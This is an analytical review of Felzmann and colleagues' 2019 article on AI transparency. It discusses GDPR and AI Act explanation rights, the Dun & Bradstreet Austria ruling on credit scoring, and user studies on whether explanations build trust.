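# "Transparency you can trust" (2019) by Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga, Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux

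## The article and its two kinds of transparency

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) means, roughly, that people can find out what a system does with information about them and how it reaches its results. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, also makes transparency a legal duty for organisations that process personal data. *Transparency you can trust* (Felzmann et al., 2019) examines what this duty means when a machine makes the decision, and whether fulfilling it brings the benefits people expect. It concludes that disclosing information may not be enough, because the information's value to the person who receives it depends on whether the organisation disclosing it deserves trust.

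The article appeared on 27 June 2019 in *Big Data & Society*, a peer-reviewed open-access journal. Heike Felzmann is a philosopher at the University of Galway who works on the ethics of AI, robots and healthcare. Eduard Fosch-Villaronga is a lawyer at Leiden University who studies the regulation of robots and AI. Christoph Lutz has a background in sociology and researches the internet and society at BI Norwegian Business School. Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux studied law and economics and wrote her doctorate on data protection by design, the practice of building legal safeguards into a system from the start. She was at the University of Zurich in 2019 and became professor of law and technology at the University of St.Gallen in August 2026. The four list their names alphabetically and state that they contributed equally.

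Lutz calls "Transparency you can trust" a "conceptual paper" in *New Article Published in Big Data & Society*. It reviews legal commentary, ethics, social science and other researchers' studies of users, and argues from these without an experiment or survey of its own. Its conclusions therefore depend on how well its authors interpreted that literature and reasoned from it. In 2026 the University of Galway's page for the article showed 323 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature.

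### Automated decisions and learned rules

The article uses "automated decision-making" to mean delegating a decision to a machine or system. It cites AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society 2019* (2019), a survey of such systems in the EU, which defines the term slightly differently. In AlgorithmWatch's definition, people delegate the execution to the system, while the decision itself stays with the person or organisation that chose to use a certain model. The second definition is more useful here because a bank that refuses loans by computer still chose the computer, the data and the cut-off score, so the bank is responsible for explaining the refusals.

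A computer can make lending decisions without any learning, using rules that staff write, such as adding points for a steady income, subtracting points for missed payments and refusing applicants below a certain total. The staff can read these rules back. Deep learning works differently, as explained in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018), which Felzmann and colleagues draw on for their definitions. A deep learning system consists of many simple linked units, and training adjusts the strength of the links to improve the system's performance. In effect, the system derives its own method of deciding. Neither the developer nor the operator knows in advance what rules it will apply to a new case, and it is also hard to reconstruct afterwards what happened in a particular case.

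The contrast is one of degree. Zerilli and colleagues concede that older systems with hand-written rules could also produce results nobody could explain, and that even a simple algorithm becomes very hard to inspect once it contains hundreds of rules. Some methods that learn from data, such as decision trees, stay at least partly open to inspection. But deep networks tend to outperform them, so an organisation that wants the most accurate system often ends up with the one that is hardest to inspect.

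In a note, Felzmann and colleagues adopt a definition of transparency as the understandability of a model. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. No one can do that with a large neural network, so transparency is a reasonable demand on such systems only if it means something less strict, as it does in the article's two main definitions.

### Before the decision and after it

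Prospective transparency means telling people, before the processing starts, what data the organisation will use and how the system reaches decisions in general. Retrospective transparency means explaining, after a particular decision, how and why the system reached it.

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of €10,000. The bank's model, which it trained on the repayment records of earlier customers, gives her a low score, and a refusal arrives within seconds. Prospective transparency would have meant a notice on the application page stating, in plain language, that the bank takes account of income, existing debts and payment history, that a model compares these with the records of past borrowers, and that applications below a certain score fail without any member of staff looking at them. With this she could have decided not to apply, or checked her credit record for mistakes first.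 Retrospective transparency begins with the refusal. The bank would tell her that her two existing loans counted most heavily against her, that her income counted slightly in her favour, and how these brought her below the cut-off. Now she can object that she paid off one of those loans in March. (Lawyers have argued at length over whether the GDPR gives her a right to such an explanation.)

Loredan (2026) still uses the distinction in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, a legal essay that sorts explanations into "global" ones before a decision and "local" ones after it. Those adjectives make clear, as the article's terms may not, that explanations differ both in when a person gets them and in whether they concern the system in general or that person's case. The two differences usually go together, but not always. A bank could answer a rejected applicant's complaint with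 a general description of its scoring model, which would come after the decision without explaining it. Or it could put a calculator on its website that shows applicants, before they apply, how the model would treat their own figures. For someone who wants to contest a refusal, whether the explanation concerns their own case matters more than when they get it.

### What an auditor needs and what an applicant needs

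Felzmann and colleagues include both inspectability and explainability in retrospective transparency. They present them almost as stages of one task, in which one should be able to inspect the system's "internals", decompose a decision to see how the system weighed things, and ultimately explain it. Their follow-up, *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), describes inspectability more precisely, as allowing a third party to examine a system and establish whether it meets defined standards of decision-making. That adds a second audience, and it is doubtful whether the same information can serve both.

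In the loan example, an auditor who suspects that the bank's model treats some neighbourhoods unfairly will want the model, the data the bank trained it on, the refusal rates for different groups and a log of individual decisions. All of this would not help the applicant, who needs a few sentences about her own case. But even if those sentences were true, the auditor could not use them to judge whether people like her are refused more often than they should be. Zerilli and colleagues argue more generally that an explanation can be adequate for its intended audience and quite inadequate for others.

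It is also possible to explain a decision without opening the system up. Zerilli and colleagues describe techniques that put queries to a model from outside and build a simpler picture of how it behaves around a given case. They reproduce four styles of explanation from a study by Binns and others, with car insurance as the example, and all four carry over easily to lending:

- how strongly each factor counted for or against the applicant;
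- what share of people with similar characteristics got the loan;
- the case of an earlier customer who resembled her and met with the same outcome;
- what would have had to differ for her to succeed, for example debts below €4,000.

None of these requires her to know anything about neural networks. None of them would satisfy an auditor either.

The article reproduces a table, adapted from work by Adrian Weller, which extends the point to other parties. Developers want transparency to find and remove errors. Users want to understand why a particular decision was made and to be able to challenge it. Regulators want to follow a decision trail in detail, especially after harm has occurred. The organisation that deploys the system wants its users to feel comfortable, "so that they keep using the system". This last aim can conflict with the others, since a bank can make an applicant comfortable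 with a refusal that she ought to contest. Felzmann and colleagues add that the table treats each group as uniform. It leaves out, for instance, people with disabilities and visitors whose conversations are picked up by a smart speaker in someone else's home.

Zerilli and colleagues doubt that anyone should demand to see a system's internals, since human decision-makers cannot show theirs. They quote a researcher who says that much human decision-making rests on the first few seconds and on how much the decision-maker likes the applicant, so a well-groomed young person has a better chance of getting a loan from a human credit checker than an unshaven one. The checker will still give respectable reasons afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues therefore favour a right to explanation under which machines must give the kind of reasons people give each other, and they warn against a double standard.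 Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that a double standard is justified in two kinds of situation. Zerilli and colleagues seem to be largely right about explanations for the person affected, who would have no use for a description of link strengths. Their comparison carries less weight against inspection, because the limits of people are a poor reason to forgo a check that is possible only with machines. An auditor can run ten thousand invented applications through a bank's model overnight, changing one detail at a time, and nobody can do this to a loan officer.

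### The argument in three steps

Felzmann and colleagues arrange their argument as thesis, antithesis and synthesis. They explain in a note that they follow no particular dialectical theory and use these terms only to structure the article.

One of the two kinds is transparency as the GDPR frames it. A data controller (the organisation that decides how to process personal data) owes information and explanation to the data subject (the person the data are about). Transparency is then something the controller hands over, and the main questions are what the controller must tell the data subject and how clearly.

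"Transparency you can trust" draws its antithesis from social science. People differ in what they need to know and in what they can do with it. Experiments on whether explanations make users more trusting or more satisfied have given mixed results. Disclosure is also a social practice with its own effects, which the literature calls performative transparency. An organisation may, for example, hide an important fact in a mass of accurate detail. Even a user who understands everything may have no practical alternative if she has already tied most of her devices to one company's services.

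In its synthesis, "Transparency you can trust" proposes a relational view of transparency. It keeps the duty to disclose but redefines disclosure as communication between provider and user, whose value to the user depends on how trustworthy the provider is.

The second step does not refute the first, nor do Felzmann and colleagues claim that it does. A legal duty to inform people is not mistaken merely because informing them fails to produce trust. The criticism weakens the case for the duty only when the duty is justified by its good effects, as Felzmann and colleagues mostly do when they write of the "positive goals associated with transparency". Someone who holds that people simply have a right to know how others make decisions about them, a view Zerilli and colleagues mention with some sympathy, could accept all the mixed experimental results and barely change their position.

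### Why a ticked box is not informed consent

The authors see one more justification for the duty, which they think is implicit in the law. In their view, the weight that the GDPR gives to information reflects an assumption about the value of informed consent. They think this assumption rests on a picture of the technology user as an autonomous individual who weighs information in light of her own convictions and values and then decides for herself. They raise two objections, one of which requires the reader to accept much more than the other.

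Postmodern, feminist and social constructionist thinkers deny that we can understand the self as independent and self-contained, because history, relationships and society shape it. "Transparency you can trust" reports this critique without defending it at length. It is unclear how much the critique damages data protection law, since a person whose wishes owe a great deal to her upbringing may still want to know why the bank turned her down.

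According to the other objection, people are autonomous, but the usual procedure, called notice and consent, fails to respect their autonomy. The provider publishes a privacy policy and the user ticks a box. The GDPR requires that consent be free and unambiguous, but ethicists, who developed their criteria largely for medicine and research, ask for considerably more. The provider would have to adapt the information to the user's characteristics and needs, tell her specifically and concretely what the system does, and avoid settings that implicitly coerce her. It would also have to help her understand and reflect, so that her choice expresses what she wants and values. Felzmann and colleagues point out that these conditions are hard to meet even when a trained professional asks for consent in person. A web form meets hardly any of them, and a voice assistant such as Alexa, whose main interface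 is not a screen, makes it difficult even to present the notice. The loan applicant's tick doesn't show that she read the policy or that she had another lender to turn to.

AlgorithmWatch reported on a Finnish case in which a lack of information was hardly the problem. A company offered to scan job applicants' private email and draw up a personality profile from it, in place of a questionnaire. Applicants only had to hand over their username and password. The company said that basically no candidate ever declined, and it considered this informed consent. The data protection ombudsman doubted that. AlgorithmWatch asked how someone looking for work could freely refuse, and then imagined a more acceptable version: sound research supports the method, no emails are kept, a trusted outsider audits the process, candidates learn the logic of the profiling model, and anyone may choose the questionnaire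 instead. Only one of these changes, explaining the model's logic, gives candidates more information. AlgorithmWatch left readers to judge whether all of them together would be enough.

The step from information to consent in "Transparency you can trust" is open to legal challenge, because consent is only one of the grounds on which the GDPR permits processing. A bank may, for example, use an applicant's data because it needs them to prepare the contract she has asked for, and it must still give her the information. Where nobody asks for consent, the information must serve another purpose, perhaps letting her notice an error or contest a refusal. The failings of the ticked box are then irrelevant, but the demand that she be able to understand what the bank tells her still applies, since a notice she cannot follow is as useless for contesting a decision as for consenting to one.

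## What European law requires to be explained

The bank's duty to explain its decision to the rejected loan applicant depends mainly on a few provisions of the GDPR. Most of them are articles, which bind the bank. One is a recital, a numbered paragraph before the articles giving the legislators' reasons. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital creates no right by itself.

- Under Article 5(1)(a), controllers must process personal data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner". Felzmann and colleagues call this a "catch-all" provision, which people invoke as a last resort when no more specific rule fits.
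- Article 12 governs form. Information must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, in clear and plain language.
- Under Article 13(2)(f), a controller that collects data from someone must tell her, without being asked, whether it uses automated decision-making. It must add "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences for her.
- Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to the same information on request, and she can make the request after a decision.
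- Article 22 forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. In the first and last of these cases she must at least be able to bring in a human, put her point of view and contest the decision.

Recital 71 lists similar safeguards and adds one, the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Felzmann and colleagues write that the recital "highlights" that the data subject has this right. This is an overstatement, because the recital only lists what the safeguards "should include".

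"Transparency you can trust" also cites the wrong article for the "steep fines" that a breach of Article 5 can bring. It cites Article 84, which leaves other penalties to the member states. The fines are in Article 83 and can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The paper also traces the transparency requirement to a 2009 conference of data protection commissioners in Madrid, although the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced already entitled people to learn the logic of automated decisions about them. Neither point affects the argument. A more important problem is that the summary of Articles 13 and 15 mentions the effects a decision must have but leaves out the word "solely". The duty to describe the logic is certain only where no human takes a real part in the decision, so a bank whose staff genuinely review every score may not owe the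 applicant this information.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

Because the right to an explanation appears in the recital and not in Article 22, researchers disagreed about whether it existed. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2017) that the GDPR creates such a right. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi denied this in an article published the same year.

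Those who argue that there is no right to explanation note that the legislators could have put one in Article 22 but did not. They also argue that Article 13 applies when the controller collects the data, before there is any decision to explain, so the "logic involved" can only mean how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, so they conclude that it should mean the same thing.

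Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017) that the right can be found in these articles, whatever the status of the recital. They consider information meaningful if the person can use it, above all to exercise her rights. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether identical wording must entitle a person to identical information at different times. The argument from timing is convincing for Article 13 but weaker for Article 15, because a person who asks after a refusal has a decision to ask about, and a general description of the model would help her little in contesting it.

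Felzmann and colleagues lean towards Selbst and Powles's view. They find the wording of the articles very close to the idea of an explanation, but think it unclear how detailed a "meaningful" one has to be. They argue that a meticulous technical account would probably defeat the purpose, so an explanation should be judged by what it does for the person who demands it. They borrow the criterion of Finale Doshi-Velez and others that an observer should be able to tell how far a particular input determined or influenced the result. The controller can meet this criterion either by giving the main factors or by showing how certain factors would alter the decision.

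These two options can give the loan applicant different information. Her existing debts may have counted most against her, but she might have been refused even without them because her income was also too low. If the bank tells her only the main factor, she may pay off her debts, apply again and be refused a second time.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Even a full and accurate explanation may reveal a bad reason. Suppose the bank's model lowers the applicant's score because she applied at one in the morning, and people who applied after midnight in the past repaid less often. The bank could tell her this in a sentence, and she would understand the refusal completely. But the pattern might be a coincidence in the data, or she might have applied late because she is a nurse who works nights.

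Felzmann and colleagues recognise this gap. They write that an explanation neither justifies the decision nor protects the person from its consequences. They turn to Wachter and Mittelstadt's (2019) proposal for a "right to reasonable inferences". It covers inferences, such as predictions and opinions, that a controller draws from a person's data, when these are hard to verify and invade her privacy or damage her reputation. Before making a decision, the controller would have to justify the inference on request by showing why it needs these data to draw the inference, why it needs the inference for its purpose, and whether its data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The bank would then have to justify using the midnight pattern before refusing anyone because of it.

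Felzmann and colleagues think that this right and a right to explanation would together provide transparency before and after a decision. But the proposed right also depends on disclosure. The bank would assure the applicant that its method is reliable, and she could test that assurance no better than she could test the model. A regulator could make more use of it. The GDPR does not explicitly contain such a right, although Recital 71 takes a step towards one by calling for "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" in profiling.

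### The refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, addressed the meaning of "meaningful information" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, CK. The company relied on an automated assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that rates people's creditworthiness.

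Dun & Bradstreet had not itself refused CK anything. But in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had held that producing a score counts as an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. Richard de la Tour (2024) recalls this ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. He was the Advocate General in CK's case, a member of the Court who gives the judges an independent, non-binding opinion. Without the SCHUFA ruling, Dun & Bradstreet could have said that it only calculated a score, and the phone company could have said that it knew nothing about the calculation.

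Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". Knowing that age, address and sex count equally, for example, would not tell her which of them lowered her score. In October 2019 an Austrian court found the information insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet supplied nothing further, but the Vienna city authorities, who had to enforce the judgment, decided that the company had done enough.

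CK challenged that decision before the Administrative Court in Vienna, which noticed that the information she had received showed a very good credit standing, whereas her actual profile rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. A court-appointed expert concluded that she needed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also concluded that Dun & Bradstreet should supply comparable scores for other people, at least 25 according to Richard de la Tour, so that she could check all this. The court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

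The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives the data subject "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result in her case. The Court first compared the provision's wording across languages. The word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness in Dutch and Portuguese, relevance in Romanian, and importance in Spanish and Polish, and the Court treated these senses as complementary. It then considered the provision's context and its main purpose, which is to let the data subject express her view and contest the decision under Article 22.

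The controller must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release, adds "and how they have been used". The controller must do this even if the system is complex. But the Court rejected much of the expert's list, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. The Viennese court could find it sufficient if Dun & Bradstreet told CK the extent to which different data would have changed the result.

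Such an answer would be much better than "equal weighting", because if CK learned that she would have passed with a different address, she would know what to contest. But several variations may be true at once, and the controller may choose which to describe. A firm could tell her that she would have passed with a higher income and not mention the address.

### Checking the explanation

The Viennese court had worried that the right would be useless if people could not verify what controllers told them, since controllers could then supply false information. Richard de la Tour shared this concern and proposed that the information be complete enough for the person to verify its accuracy and check for an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result.

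The judges did not repeat that formula. They required Dun & Bradstreet to explain the difference between the score it had given CK and the actual profile, and pointed out that she could also ask for the profile itself. She is entitled to a true explanation, but the ruling does not clearly entitle her to everything she would need to check it. She could tell that the explanation she received was false only because the good score was so hard to reconcile with the refusal. A false explanation that matched the refusal would have been much harder to detect.

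Trade secrets make checking even harder. Dun & Bradstreet had argued that secrecy excused it from telling CK more, and Austrian law generally denied access that would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exception. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the information includes other people's data. Richard de la Tour expected few real conflicts, because the company need not disclose the algorithm anyway. When a conflict does arise, the authority or court may see material that the customer never sees, and she has to rely on its judgment.

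The ruling settles whether Article 15 contains a right to explanation and partly answers Felzmann and colleagues' question about detail. The case law now matches their view that an explanation must serve the person who asks for it rather than aim for technical completeness. It also matches their suggestion that a controller may show how a change in the data would alter the decision. This agreement is not evidence that their article influenced the ruling. Richard de la Tour lists nine academic works on the disputed phrase in a single footnote, including the three from 2017, but he does not cite the article by Felzmann and colleagues anywhere in his opinion. The ruling also does not resolve Wachter and Mittelstadt's concern, since a company can explain the principles it actually applied without showing that they were reasonable.

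CK's experience suggests that a right may be of little use in practice. More than five years passed between the first Austrian judgment in her favour and the Court's ruling, and the case then had to go back to the court in Vienna for a decision.

### Who is owed what under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds transparency duties that depend on the type of system. Its strictest rules concern "high-risk" systems, many of which fall under the uses listed in Annex III. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report for an Austrian ministry, notes that credit scoring is one of these uses. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. If a bank buys its scoring model from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

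| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer | Instructions, and a system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output |
| Article 50(1) | Provider of a system that interacts with people | Its users | Notice that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
| Article 50(2) | Provider of a system that generates content | Anyone who checks the content | A machine-readable mark |
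| Article 50(3) | Deployer of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | People exposed to it | Notice that the system is in operation |
| Article 50(4) | Deployer who publishes deepfakes or certain texts on matters of public interest | The audience | Disclosure that AI made or altered the content |
| Article 86 | Deployer of most Annex III systems | The person affected by a decision | An explanation |

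Only Article 86 gives the loan applicant an explanation of the decision in her own case. Article 13 may help her indirectly, because the bank needs to understand its supplier's model to explain it to her. Article 50 would let her know that she was chatting with a machine, but not why the bank rejected her application.

Article 86 of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires the deployer to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. It also covers decisions the deployer bases on the system's output, so a refusal by a loan officer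 who relied on the score can qualify. But Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, people in CK's position have that right under the GDPR, so Article 86 will probably apply mainly to decisions that people make using an AI system's output.

Hospes and colleagues note that Article 86 does not specify in detail what a company must disclose. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC says it wants explanations that enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The Court of Justice gave the GDPR right the same purpose, and courts may well interpret Article 86 the same way.

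### When the duties apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 13. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, explains that providers of content-generating systems already on the market by that date had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable mark, but that the other duties in Article 50 were not delayed.

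The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so it too has formally applied since 2 August 2026. In practice, it seems to apply to almost nothing yet. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are postponed to December 2027, and under the amended Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems in service before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A bank that keeps its present scoring model unchanged might therefore never owe an explanation under Article 86, though it would still owe one under the GDPR for solely automated decisions.

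In November 2024, before these dates, a Bulgarian court asked the Court of Justice whether Article 86 entitles a phone customer to know how a company's system generated her bills, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, counted two pending cases that invoked the article and thought that neither could succeed on that basis yet. The Bulgarian case faces an obstacle besides timing, because phone billing is not among the uses listed in Annex III.

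The GDPR may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the AI Act amendment in a package that also included a separate proposal to revise Article 22. Under that proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The regulation of July 2026 leaves Article 22 unchanged. If legislators adopt the proposal, lenders will find it easier to justify fully automated decisions, and more applicants will depend on the explanation that comes with a refusal.

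## Why disclosure does not reliably produce trust

A loan applicant may receive all the information European law entitles her to and still not trust the bank. In the antithesis of "Transparency you can trust", Felzmann and colleagues ask how disclosure affects the people who receive it. Weller tabulates what developers, users, regulators, deployers and society want from transparency, and lists building trust as an aim only for users. Transparency can serve developers and regulators by showing them that nobody should trust the system, while society wants to know a system's strengths and limitations and overcome "a reasonable fear of the unknown". A study that measures trust therefore tests only some of the aims of transparency.

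Users also differ from one another. Felzmann and colleagues consider both bystanders whom a smart speaker overhears and people with disabilities, who often use assistive technology in settings that involve several other people. A care robot may have to be understandable to a resident, a nurse and a visiting relative, who have different knowledge and abilities. Even people without impairments struggle to use the information they receive effectively, according to research on disclosure and consent in many fields.

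These needs differ more in newer systems. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who build and use systems in which several language models divide up a task and pass results to one another. Some interviewees wanted detailed logs of these exchanges so that developers could find the source of an error. They recommended giving users short summaries and a plain account of what the system cannot do, which one interviewee said products very rarely give. These are the views of builders at one company about what ordinary users need.

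### Eleven user studies

Felzmann and colleagues tabulate eleven studies, published between 2000 and 2018, of how transparency affects individual users. They call the results mixed, and this is partly because the studies measured different things. According to the table, only six measured trust. Explanations increased trust in three of these, which tested a system that recognises what a person is doing, a music recommender and an environmental phone app. One study found no effect on trust, and in the other two the effect depended on how much the explanation revealed. The remaining five measured outcomes such as satisfaction, acceptance of recommendations, awareness of an algorithm, or whether people blamed a robot.

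*The effects of transparency on trust* (Cramer, Evers and colleagues, 2008) found that transparency had no significant effect on people's trust in a program that recommends artworks from the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. Participants used the program to choose six works for a short presentation about their tastes. In one version, a "why" link listed what a recommended work had in common with works the person had rated highly, such as the artist or the theme. Another version showed how certain the program was of each recommendation, as a percentage, and a third showed neither. People with the "why" link typically included two recommended works among their six, compared with one for people without it. Their trust in the program was slightly higher (a median of 4.7 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale), but chance could easily explain the difference. The certainty percentages had no significant effect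 on trust or on the number of recommended works people chose.

This experiment had about 20 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest increase in trust. Its main analysis also covers only 60 of the 82 participants. Cramer and colleagues excluded, among others, anyone who had the "why" link but never used it. They therefore compared people interested enough to open an explanation with a group that was not selected in this way, which may have exaggerated the effect on acceptance.

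Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, studied how people react when they learn that an algorithm exists. Of the 40 Facebook users they recruited in and around Champaign, Illinois, 25 (62.5%) did not know that the News Feed left out some of their friends' posts. The researchers then showed each participant two columns, one with every post by their friends and one with only the posts that Facebook had displayed. Many were surprised, and some were angry. The title quotes a participant who had never seen a friend's posts and had concluded that the two were not close.

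The anger mostly faded. More than half of the participants came to appreciate the filtering once they saw what it removed, and when they could rearrange a sample of posts, they moved an average of only 17% between "shown" and "hidden". Of the 30 who answered a follow-up two to six months later, 24 were at least as satisfied with the News Feed as before, and six were less satisfied. One had stopped using Facebook, saying "I felt like I was being lied to". Felzmann and colleagues report that participants grew more satisfied as the study went on, which is true relative to their initial shock, but most ended up about as satisfied as they were before they knew about the algorithm. The study had no control group, and the ten people who did not answer the follow-up may have felt differently. Social Science Space dates the main fieldwork to 2013, so the awareness figure is weak evidence about Facebook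 users today.

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) tested how trust varies with the amount of information revealed. In an online course, students graded one another's essays, and an algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh, lenient or unreliable graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 students to three groups. The first saw only their final grade, the second also saw an explanation of the adjustment, and the third saw the explanation, the original grades from their peers and how the algorithm had changed them. Students had also graded their own essays, and Kizilcec counted them as disappointed if they had given themselves a grade more than two points above the one they received. The students' average trust, on a scale from 0 to 6, was as follows.

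| What students saw | Grade about as expected | Grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, explanation and peers' grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Disappointed students trusted the grading less than the others, except when they saw the explanation without their peers' grades. Across all students, the amount of information did not significantly affect trust. Felzmann and colleagues state in a table that high transparency leads to low trust when the system violates people's expectations, but the table omits that disappointed students who got no explanation were almost as distrustful. Someone who read only the table might conclude that giving no explanation is safer.

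Kizilcec infers that interfaces should reveal neither too little nor too much. This is a broad conclusion to draw from 103 students divided into six groups, especially as Kizilcec reports no direct comparison between the three disappointed groups. The trust score also averages four questions, one of which asks how well students understand how their grade is computed. An explanation that improved only their understanding would therefore have raised the trust score too. The explanation also told students that the algorithm corrected for bias, so it may have reassured them by presenting the procedure as fair. Kizilcec acknowledges that such a description may be necessary for a positive response.

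Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018), in *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, ran an online experiment on Facebook's News Feed that compared explanations of what the algorithm does, how it does it, why it does it and what its objective is. All four kinds made participants more aware of how the system works and helped them decide whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. They were less useful for judging whether the results were correct, or whether the system behaved sensibly and consistently. Felzmann and colleagues add that the "what" and "how" explanations worked better than the other two.

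Felzmann and colleagues do not say how they searched for studies or why they chose these eleven, so the table cannot show how often explanations increase trust. Counting positive and negative results would mean little anyway, because the studies differ so much. One is about museum recommendations and another is about grades that decide whether a student passes. Felzmann and colleagues also point out that most of the studies took place in the United States, and suggest that results might differ in European countries with more trust in institutions. That is plausible, but none of the eleven studies, as the paper describes them, tests it. The studies also don't cover cases where a bank, an employer or a public authority refuses someone something they need.

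### Evidence since 2019

Later work suggests one reason why the results conflict. Yu and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making Transparency and Employees’ Trust*, gave 235 people with work experience a scenario in which an AI system made decisions about employees. Some learned only the decision, while others also learned the reasons and the process. The second group saw the system as more transparent, and people who saw it as more transparent tended to find it both more effective and more uncomfortable. Perceived effectiveness was associated with more trust and discomfort with less, so transparency could raise or lower trust overall, depending on which was stronger. Yu and Li suggest that when people can follow an AI's reasoning, it seems more human and therefore more of a threat to human workers, which makes them uncomfortable. This explanation is speculative, and people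 imagining a job may react differently from people who could lose one.

A disclosure may also state only that AI was involved, as several of the notices under Article 50 of the AI Act do. Experiments have had mixed results on whether this lowers trust, as Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*. In a 2019 experiment by Jakesch and others, participants read human-written Airbnb profiles and trusted hosts less if they were labelled as having used an AI writing assistant. In a larger 2024 experiment, Li and Yang labelled both AI-generated misinformation and human-written content as AI-generated, and found no significant effect on how accurate or credible readers thought it was. The setting may explain the difference, since a guest choosing a room relies on the host's sincerity, and a host who leaves the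 writing to AI may seem less sincere.

Joos and colleagues asked 214 people to rate unlabeled LinkedIn-style posts, some of them originals from before 2020 and others AI-altered versions. The alteration had no detectable effect on how trustworthy or transparent readers found the posts, and readers who tried to identify the altered ones were right 49% of the time. The highest ratings, including those for transparency, went to posts altered with a prompt that included an instruction to add an idea not in the original.

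If labels lower trust, a company that discloses its use of AI loses some trust that a competitor keeps by saying nothing. A legal duty to label removes the competitor's advantage only if it applies to both companies and someone enforces it.

### When an explanation should lower trust

Suppose the bank tells the nurse that it marked her down for applying at one in the morning. If she then trusts the bank's model less, the explanation has helped her, but it would count as a failure in an experiment that measured only trust. Her trust in the bank can be higher or lower than the bank deserves. Researchers could run a better test by varying the quality of the system as well as the explanation, and checking whether people come to trust the good system more and the bad one less.

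*The effects of transparency on perceived and actual competence* (Cramer, Wielinga and colleagues, 2008) had already provided some evidence of this kind. It compared how competent people thought the art recommender was with how well it performed. The two were related only when people could see why it recommended a work. On this measure the explanations worked, even though the experiment on trust had found no significant effect.

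In the trust experiment, Cramer and colleagues checked how well 21 of the participants understood the recommender and found no correlation between their actual and perceived understanding. They also cite research by Dzindolet and others in which explaining why an automated tool might make errors increased people's trust in it, even when that trust was not warranted.

Kizilcec's disappointed students are hard to classify for the same reason. They may have lost trust because they had overrated their own essays, or because they saw from their peers' grades that the process was unreliable. Kizilcec mentions an earlier online course in which 66% of the median peer grades came within 10% of the instructor's grade, so some distrust would have been reasonable. But the experiment did not establish which students had received a wrong grade.

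Felzmann and colleagues conclude from their table that there is "no clear use case" for making intelligent systems more transparent from a pragmatic and user-centred perspective. They accept that the duty to be transparent has strong ethical support, but warn that companies face costs for uncertain benefits. The table does not justify such a broad conclusion, since a user can benefit from losing confidence in a bad system. Rader and colleagues provide a better reason to doubt the value of transparency than any of the results on trust. If explanations help people least in judging whether a result is correct, they will often be of little use to someone deciding whether to contest a refusal.

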